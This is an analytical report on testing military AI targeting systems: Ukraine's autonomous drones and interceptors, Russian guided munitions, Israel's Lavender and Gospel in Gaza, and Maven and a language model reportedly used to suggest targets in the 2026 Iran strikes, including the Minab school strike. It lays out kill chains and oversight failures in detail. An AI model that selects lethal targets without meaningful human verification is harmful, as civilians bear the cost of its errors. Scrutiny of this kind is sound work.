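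If a pilot has already chosen the target, the guidance module must stay on it, though it would be unfair to require the module to recognise civilians too. A test with only one vehicle can't show whether the module would switch to another. The same seven teams could have flown against an armoured vehicle passing close to a parked bus. A hit on the bus would have been a useful result, even if the manufacturer lost a contract because of it.

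### The drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who runs the company Aero Center, described a test in which drones had chosen and killed people by themselves. He told the magazine New Scientist at an event at the Ukrainian embassy in London that a unit had launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026).

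The drones flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". They had no radio link and sent no video. The software searched the area and attacked what it found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He said this was a single test and his side had never used the method more widely.

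The evidence for this is weak. No footage shows the attack. The team inferred afterwards that its drones had caused the deaths, but artillery and other drones were also killing people at that front. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there and did not name the unit that was. The Ukrainian defence ministry did not comment. His statements were still the only evidence in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The date is also uncertain, because he placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, not 2024.

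There are also reasons to take him seriously. He named a place, a number of drones and a modest result, and he admitted that the method had gone no further. The technology was plausible too. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet combined every step from navigation to the strike, but one developer said that both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. According to AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*, a Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit used only semi-autonomous tools, with a person choosing the target and starting the attack. His statement covers only one unit and can't rule out a secret trial by another.

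If the account is true, it was a poor test. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and nobody has reported what happened to the other drones. Without video, the team could not count the people or vehicles that the software detected but did not attack. Nor could they check whether the soldiers who died were already wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the law of war would have protected them. Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons without a data link may leave no operator log or video for investigators.

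The main safeguard was apparently the choice of area. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, said that drones enter autonomous mode so far from their own side that they lack the energy to return, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. That distance protects Ukrainian troops but not civilians who have stayed behind in ruined towns.

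Ukraine's current rules require a person to verify the target before the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants to drop this requirement, and officials at the London event indicated the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

### Largely automated interceptors

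The case for automation is strongest for interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. Russia launches large numbers of Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and an interceptor has little time to reach them. A Shahed has no one on board, so the software does not have to tell a soldier from a civilian when attacking one.

UNITED24 Media reported that interceptors accounted for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills by 2026 and that their best success rate with AI assistance was 95%. Ukraine's rule on human verification also applies to interceptors. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that fully automatic interceptors did not yet exist by late 2025, but that Ukraine had "partly implemented" the idea in some devices. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, thought there could be thousands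 of fully automatic interceptors by the end of 2026.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need a person only for the last step. If many drones attacked at once, one operator might have to approve a long list of targets in seconds, so a test would have to include that operator. It should also include friendly drones and aircraft, because those are what a faulty interceptor is most likely to hit by mistake. Ukraine has published how often interceptors hit their targets, but not how often they attack friendly aircraft.

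Automation is also moving to ground robots, and combat appears to be part of the testing. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the company TENCORE had tested an AI navigation system for ground vehicles during a combat mission. A navigation fault could strand a robot or send it into friendly troops, but it would not by itself cause the robot to select a person to attack.

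### What is known about Russian drones

Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A trial with a single vehicle on open ground could miss this kind of fault. Russia also makes a smaller drone, the Tyuvik, which flies itself to a target that an operator has chosen. Its developers first presented and tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production eleven months later.

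In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a Russian drone that flies in groups of two to six and reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator's approval. Russian forces were said to be launching 30 to 50 a day in what looked like combat trials. If that is right, Russia was routinely using autonomous weapons when Ukraine did not admit to using any. But the report comes from the Ukrainian side, and examining a captured drone's computer and camera does not prove how its operators use it. Russia has not published test results for any of these systems or explained what tests they must pass before use.

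### Ukraine's case for early use

Ukraine's first argument is national survival. Russia has more soldiers, and Ukrainian commanders want to replace people at the front with machines wherever they can. Konstantin Kryvolap, a Ukrainian aviation expert, accepts that letting AI decide to use force would make little sense in peacetime, but thinks war changes this because jamming can cut the operator off from the drone. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This prediction about how states behave doesn't show that each shortcut is justified.

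The argument that Ukraine's survival justified early use is strong for terminal guidance. The pilot still picks the target, the module is cheap, and for much of the war drones without it missed most of the time. Guidance may also reduce accidental harm, since a jammed drone can come down with a live warhead, but nobody has published figures that would settle this. The argument is weaker for drones that choose people to attack. The only reported use killed about two soldiers, and Kokhanovskyy himself says the armed forces did not adopt the method, so Ukraine does not seem to have depended on it.

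The government's second argument is that people choose the targets. The ministry repeats this in nearly every announcement about AI drones, and the way VGI-9 works supports it. But the pilot's choice depends on the quality of the video, and CSIS notes that many FPV drones still send poor analogue video because it is cheap and reliable. A pilot who locks on early to avoid jamming sees the target from further away and cannot call off the attack if the link then fails. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for someone to step out of a vehicle or for another car to pull up beside it.

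Official statements have also been inconsistent. In May 2025 Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced that Brave1 had battle-tested a "mother drone" that could autonomously find and strike targets up to 300 km away with two smaller drones. It is unclear at what stage a person approved the target. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and UNITED24 Media found no official framework for deploying such weapons, even though the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous attacks. Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast machine. His criticism applies more to software that proposes targets than to a pilot who finds a truck in the video and presses a switch.

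Ukraine can also correct some faults quickly. Zvook is a network of microphones used to listen for air attacks. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of the drone's sound to retrain the software, and then updates every station remotely. Ukrainian developers prefer small models that they can retrain as Russian camouflage changes.

Quick correction works best for faults that users notice. Zvook's operators learn that the system missed a Shahed when one arrives without a warning, and a pilot can see guidance miss a tank if the video is still running. If jamming cuts the video after lock-on, the pilot may have to send another drone to see what the first one hit. Ukrainian units often check their strikes this way, and those recordings could show how often guided drones hit something other than the chosen target. The ministry has not published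 that rate, although it already uses battlefield results to decide which manufacturers receive most of the money.

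## How were Israel's targeting systems checked before and during the Gaza war?

In Gaza, Israeli officers used decision-support systems that suggested which buildings and people to attack, whereas a Ukrainian pilot with terminal guidance still has to find the target. The best-known check on these systems took place about two weeks into the war. According to anonymous intelligence officers, the army reviewed several hundred names from a system called Lavender and judged about 90% of them correct. They said it then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) deny that their rules ever allowed this.

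The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By December 2024, health officials in Hamas-run Gaza had counted 45,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating civilians from fighters.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six intelligence officers who served in the war. They spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on The New York Times's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, mostly anonymous. Some sources may have spoken to more than one outlet. Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without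 government approval, which explains the anonymity, but readers can't judge how much an unnamed source was in a position to see.

### What the three systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data to suggest buildings and other sites as targets. The IDF first used it in combat in 2021. One of its image tools searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

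The six officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It was trained on data about known members. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changed their address or phone number.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of listed people and alerts an officer when one of them seems to be at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm any other technical details.

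### How a name became a strike

The six officers described this sequence for suspected junior militants early in the war:

1. Lavender gave a man a score above the threshold that officers had set.
2. An officer checked that the target was male, for example by listening to a voice on the phone. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake.
3. "Where's Daddy?" reported that his phone had reached the family home.
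4. Software estimated how many civilians were in the building.
5. If the estimate was within a preset limit, officers could approve the strike, usually with an unguided bomb.
6. The air force bombed the house, sometimes hours later.

A source described one case in which the target was at home at 8 p.m. and the bomb fell at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house, but two other families with children were in the building.

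Kingsley reports that to estimate how many civilians were in a building, the Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. If three-quarters of the phones in a sector were no longer active, the model counted a house with ten residents as holding 2.5 people. These estimates could be wrong because families were sheltering together, batteries were running out, and young children don't carry phones. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, according to two US officials. Israeli officers rarely counted the civilians killed in a strike, so they could not find out how far off the estimates were.

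Part of this account does not depend on anonymous sources. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently posted by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website. The data covered the same 620 blocks, and its population figures matched a census about ten years old.

### Checks before the war

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept a "target bank" of sites and people in Gaza long before 2023. People who spoke to The Washington Post said analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. These checks applied to individual targets and didn't measure how often the software was wrong, but the unit did audit some of its tools. One audit found that a language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer. Another found that Arabic-language software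 missed important slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell which calls were about bombs.

Commanders had little chance to compare the software with human analysts. Their daily reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former senior official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew.

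The tools also had a short combat record. An Israeli officer known as Colonel Yoav, who led data science and AI at Unit 8200, said in a 2023 lecture that a system for finding "dangerous people" had identified missile squad commanders during the 11-day war of May 2021. This is some evidence that the method could find people the army considered important. But the unit could study a few commanders in detail, while in 2023 the army wanted to identify tens of thousands of junior fighters. Nobody has published a pre-war test of Lavender for that task.

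### The sample check on Lavender

The army used Lavender only as an aid at first, according to the six officers. Then intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names, found 90% of them correct, and the army approved sweeping use of the list. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. If the 90% applied to all of them, the number of wrong names would be

37,000 × 0.1 = 3,700

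These are people wrongly listed, not people killed, since the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

The reports do not give the exact sample size. For 300 names, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The true share of correct names would then probably lie between 86.6% and 93.4%, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. Checking 3,000 names would have cut the margin to about one point, but it would not have fixed the more serious problems with the check.

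The reviewers needed a way to know whether a name was correct. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war, so there can't have been many confirmed cases to compare the list with. The Guardian, which had early access to the same six accounts, reported in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) that the unit that developed Lavender also checked it. The reviewers probably relied on intercepted calls and phone records like those Lavender had already scored. If so, phone habits that misled the software could have misled them too. Under the Pentagon's manual on AI tests, independent testers get their own data, which is meant to prevent this problem.

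The definition of a correct answer was also loose. The sample reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas also ran Gaza's government and police. The IDF's own rules allow attacks on members of an armed group and on people directly taking part in hostilities, and a civil defence worker is normally neither. Yet a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A reviewer who used the same definition would have counted it as correct when the system flagged a civil defence worker.

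The size of the list is another reason for doubt. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Islamic Jihad's fighters or low estimates could account for the difference, but Lavender would still have had to identify nearly every fighter in Gaza, including thousands whom Israel had never tracked. A broader definition of "militant" is at least as likely to explain the number.

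Officers also moved the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that at times the list filled up with police officers and civil defence staff. The names added by a lower threshold are the ones the software is less sure about, so a check made at a higher threshold does not cover them. In this example with invented numbers, the sample correctly finds that 90% of a list of 20,000 are militants, and officers then lower the threshold:

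| | Names | Militants | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Added by lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 |
| Full list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 |

Only 76% of the longer list is correct, but the army could still truthfully say that a random sample was 90% correct. The published accounts do not give the threshold at the time of the real check.

The war could have made Lavender's scores less reliable. By late November 2023 it had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, and many ordinary families were changing addresses and phones, which could raise their scores. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender wrongly flagged about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. If displacement had raised that rate to one in 200, about 11,000 names would have been wrong. A check two weeks into the war would have missed any later rise, and no source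 has described a second check.

For a strike to reach the intended person, three things had to be right. Lavender had to name the right person, and according to B., most of its mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The phone also had to lead officers to the right house, and the man had to be there when the bomb fell. If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 73% of strikes would reach the intended person.

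### Twenty seconds or five hours

The 20-second figure for human review comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each target and handled dozens a day. He felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The voice check he described could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

Other officers described more careful checks. Analysts told The Washington Post that vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Some officers told The New York Times that they confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three others said their units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation. Some units therefore probably did take only 20 seconds, but that figure is not an average for the whole army.

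The reported rules for corroboration also loosened in stages. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. The army cut this to one at the start of the war, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any. The cut to one appears to have been deliberate, but the attacks without corroboration look more like normalization of deviance, especially since B. said that officers stopped making fuller checks after the system kept "getting it right". Without written orders and dated records, outsiders can't tell whether commanders also approved attacking without corroboration.

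One officer defended the short checks by saying that there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant. But about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre early in the war. If they had divided up 37,000 names and spent an hour on each, every soldier would have needed about ten 12-hour shifts. This is only a rough estimate, because they had other work and some of the information would have gone stale in that time, but it suggests that a proper review of each name would have delayed the strikes by weeks rather than years.

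Lawyers were also short of time. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) used Israeli figures to calculate that the air force hit about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours. He guessed that ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. He thought this was too little for careful review. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied that lawyers need not see every target if commanders know the law well. But he said his own reviews, in a much slower war, had prevented mistakes several times that would have killed civilians.

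### The Israeli military's account

In its fullest public statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF describes the Gospel and Lavender as aids for analysts. It says the Gospel suggests objects for closer review, while Lavender is a database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and being listed does not by itself make someone a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. Officers must also weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

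Most of this describes what the rules require, while the anonymous officers described what people did, so both accounts could be largely true. Elliott reaches a similar conclusion. The military also told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender.

One of the denials is harder to accept. The IDF told The Guardian in 2024 that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In his lecture a year earlier, Colonel Yoav had described software that learned the features of known Hamas members and ranked other people by their similarity to them. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The military may use the name Lavender only for the database and another name for the software that produces the scores, but its own officer still described a system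 that makes such predictions.

The military also says that its tools reduce mistakes and civilian deaths. This could be true of a tool that lets an analyst see every source on a building at once. B. made a different argument for automation, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testing either claim would require comparing the errors people make with and without the software under the same pressure, and the army has not published such a comparison.

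### Did the software or the rules cause the deaths?

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's military leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit was often zero and rarely reached ten. Kingsley reports that a senior officer defended the order by saying Israel believed it faced an existential threat. The +972 Magazine sources said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians and changed over time.

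These limits allowed far more deaths than a 10% error rate would cause. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on junior militants, each with up to 15 civilian deaths permitted. If 10% of the names are wrong, ten strikes target the wrong man. Each could kill him and up to 15 people around him, for a total of up to 160 deaths. The other 90 strikes hit real militants and could still kill 1,350 civilians. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of what happened. In this example, eliminating Lavender's errors would prevent only about a tenth of the deaths that the rules allowed.

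The timing also suggests that the army's rules for strikes contributed to the civilian deaths. Sources place the approval of Lavender about two weeks into the war. By then, Gaza's authorities had counted the bodies of 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. On 10 October, an Israeli jet bombed a house in central Gaza to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, and also killed 20 members of his family. When Israel bombed his home in 2014, it warned the neighbours first and nobody died. Israeli intelligence already knew him well, so the army did not need Lavender to find him. In the first five days of the war, the military classed about half of its targets as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, rather than the homes of junior fighters.

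One of the six officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, the army approved Lavender just as those strikes were ending. Another said nearly everyone on Lavender's list went into the tracking systems a few weeks into the war. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Lavender's share of the deaths depends heavily on which is more accurate.

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that people are to blame for the failures because they chose the thresholds, the bombs and the limits on civilian harm. But he also concludes that Israel used AI to expand its targeting and make it faster. This matters because the number of deaths depends on the number of strikes as well as the deaths in each. According to intelligence sources, the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after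 three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021, at 100 to 200 attacks a day. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, and the Gospel helped to add targets when the list ran low. With the same rules and no such software, the army might have made fewer strikes, or it might have bombed just as much on poorer information.

The military holds records that could settle much of this:

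- **The original check.** The sample's date, threshold, reviewers and definition of a militant would show what the 90% meant.
- **Rejected names.** Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says that officers sometimes sent the machine's suggestions back. If about 10% of Lavender's names were wrong and analysts rejected almost none, their review was not working.
- **Changes to the threshold.** If it fell whenever commanders demanded more targets, their demands drove the list, as B. claims.
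- **Deaths per strike.** Under the same civilian limit, strikes that began with a software suggestion could have killed more civilians than strikes that began with an analyst's own work. That would count against the software. Similar numbers would point to the rules.

The last comparison may be impossible, because the army reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants.

### Newer tools

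Israel also used other tools for the first time during the war. In October 2023 it used one to find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. The Jerusalem Post, citing an April 2025 New York Times report, wrote that engineers had developed the underlying technology about a decade earlier, but that the military first used it in an attack on Biari, soon after Unit 8200 had added AI to it. Four Israeli officials said that the military cleared AI technology for use immediately after the 7 October attack. The strike killed Biari and, as the monitoring group Airwars estimated, at least 125 other people. The tool seems to have located Biari correctly, but one success is little evidence of how often it would make mistakes.

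Unit 8200 has also built a language model similar to ChatGPT. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025, reported that the unit was training it on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. A former military intelligence technologist had partly revealed the project in a public talk, so the evidence does not come only from anonymous sources. Training on everyday speech could fix some of the slang errors the earlier audit found. To check this, the unit would need people with excellent Arabic to compare the model's summaries with the original calls, but it had cut its Arabic specialists before the war to make room for engineers.

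By 2026 Israel was using newer data systems in its campaign in Iran and Lebanon. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands Matzpen, the military's data and applications unit, said that headquarters, pilots and soldiers now all had "the same system with the same data", according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. This should help with one of the problems in Gaza, where six officers said that databases sometimes held outdated information. Corrections can now reach every unit at once, although errors such as a wrong address can too.

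## What is known about AI in the 2026 strikes on Iran?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System to help find and rank targets, much as Israeli officers used the Gospel in Gaza. On the first morning, American missiles apparently hit a primary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials have since blamed old intelligence, commanders who bypassed warnings, and staff who trusted Maven to catch mistakes. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and no public test shows how accurately people choose targets with Maven.

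### From drone video to target lists

Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. According to ARI, a policy group that wants Congress to regulate AI weapons, the Pentagon used machine learning to pick out objects of interest, and people decided what to do about them. US forces have used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, according to *Testing the Limits*, a paper by Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University.

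The current version, built by the American software company Palantir, covers much more of the work. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Published accounts suggest that a fixed site in Iran went through roughly these steps:

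1. An intelligence database listed the site as military.
2. Staff fed it into Maven along with other candidates.
3. Maven recommended which sites to attack first. Senior officials said it also helped to choose the weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
4. Commanders approved the strike.

Testers can score an image recogniser on labelled pictures, but that would miss errors in the records of what each building is used for. Maven could recognise every truck and radar in its test set and still recommend a school as a target, because somebody had recorded the building as a naval base years earlier.

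During the war, Maven's users reportedly also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a "point of interest" could become a target a few minutes later. Without records of Claude's inputs and outputs, outsiders can't tell whether it was summarising documents or effectively determining which sites officers looked at.

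A language model can also make up facts. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The US military nearly boarded the ship. In Minab, by contrast, the false information was already in the database.

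### How many strikes and how many deaths?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Shoker and Dorsey also report more than 13,000, but over 38 days, and they attribute the total to US strikes, while O'Connor describes a joint campaign. These totals almost certainly come from the militaries, because nobody else could have counted strikes across Iran. Neither account explains what counts as one target. In Minab, for example, missiles hit at least five buildings in one compound, which could count as one target or several.

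Over 38 days, the average is

13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 targets a day

or about a third of the first day's pace. Israel attacked about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, so the average in Iran was not a record. The opening was unusually fast, though. Shoker and Dorsey write that there were more strikes in the first 100 hours than in the first six months of the campaign against the Islamic State. They also write that the United States credits its AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day. That would come to 38,000 in 38 days, so either officers rejected most of the proposals or the rate applies only to the start of the war.

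Many people work on targets at the same time, and planners can prepare a first-day list weeks ahead, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets does not show that officers spent 86 seconds on each.

Airwars, a monitoring group in London, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war, according to Shoker and Dorsey. The group works from open sources. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how it spent months checking the identities of people killed in the Minab strike. The total may be too low because Iran shut down the internet on the first day and kept most foreign journalists out. The total also covers deaths from the whole war, whether or not anyone used AI to choose the target.

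Dividing the two totals gives about one civilian death for every eight targets, but the totals end two days apart and may cover different forces. Even with a reliable ratio, researchers would need to compare these strikes with similar ones that officers planned without Maven to learn whether it reduced or increased civilian deaths.

### The Minab school strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on Saturday, 28 February, a school day in Iran. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, far to the south, called parents to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and set off for the supermarket. Two younger relatives stayed at the school because their own father was on his way, a resident told the Associated Press. About ten minutes later, explosions brought down the school.

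Airwars has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 staff. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported the higher figure.

The evidence strongly suggests that the United States struck the school. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and weapons experts thought fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk. According to Just Security, no other country in the war is known to operate that missile. It is still uncertain how many missiles hit the school.

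The building had once been part of the base, which belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 2018 the images showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military.

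Torpey relays an account that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg of how the site stayed on the target list. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The people who built the strike package never saw the notes. Maven then recommended the site as a first-day target. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

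Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, software that repeated the warnings might have made little difference to those commanders.

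Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Semafor also reported that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. This account is a good reason not to blame an image recogniser or Claude, since there is no public evidence that either mistook a school for a base, but it doesn't rule out fault in Maven as a whole. People made the wrong entry and ignored the warnings, but Maven put the entry on a list for the first day, and some of its users overestimated how much it had checked.

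The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran gave a somewhat different account in September. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not verified it well enough, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Both accounts could be true, but they have different implications for how long the strike could have waited. A strike on a fixed building can wait a day while someone checks a recent photograph, whereas a commander may leave within the hour.

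The UN mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. It had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack and had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information.

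### What the companies and the Pentagon have said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing points to a failure of its software. Two people who know the company's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically possible, although nobody has published how many old records it misses or how many good ones it flags by mistake.

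According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. If Anthropic does not know, it can't use the case to improve its tests. Only the military can say what, if anything, Claude was asked and how it replied.

The Pentagon has said little. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump has at different times blamed Iran for the attack, called it a mistake, and suggested that nobody will ever establish what happened.

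An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. A US official told Cohen that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of missteps. That could explain a delay of a few months, but the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

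The military also skipped a standard check. Analysts first establish whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target, and in this case they finished within a week. In a third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it to. The US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources objected that the military could have done both, and that Central Command had shared what investigators learned with only a handful of officers while other commanders were still launching strikes.

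### What tests are public?

The Pentagon has published one relevant figure, which measures speed. Its annual report to Congress on civilian protection describes a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. In an Army exercise, they reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. The figure would be more useful if the report also gave the number of schools and clinics that users missed.

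No comparable figure is public for Maven and Claude in the Iran strikes. The Pentagon's rules exempt generative AI and most decision-support systems, so officials may not have needed a test or a waiver. They may still have run secret tests, but users reportedly misunderstood what Maven checked, which suggests a gap in any such tests or in the training that followed.

ARI wants suppliers to document a system's assessments and known failure modes before they win a contract. A one-sentence note there that Maven did not look for old records could have corrected this misunderstanding with very little effort, if users had read it.

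### Testing the whole workflow

Shoker and Dorsey argue that militaries should test the whole workflow, meaning the model, its data and interface, the staff who use it, the chain of command, and the speed at which they all work. A model that does well on a benchmark may do much worse when people have to judge thousands of its outputs in seconds.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate targets have dangerously old records. There are three checks: a warning in the database, an officer who uses Maven, and a civilian-harm specialist. Each catches 80% of the old records, independently of the others. The number that get through is

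50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4
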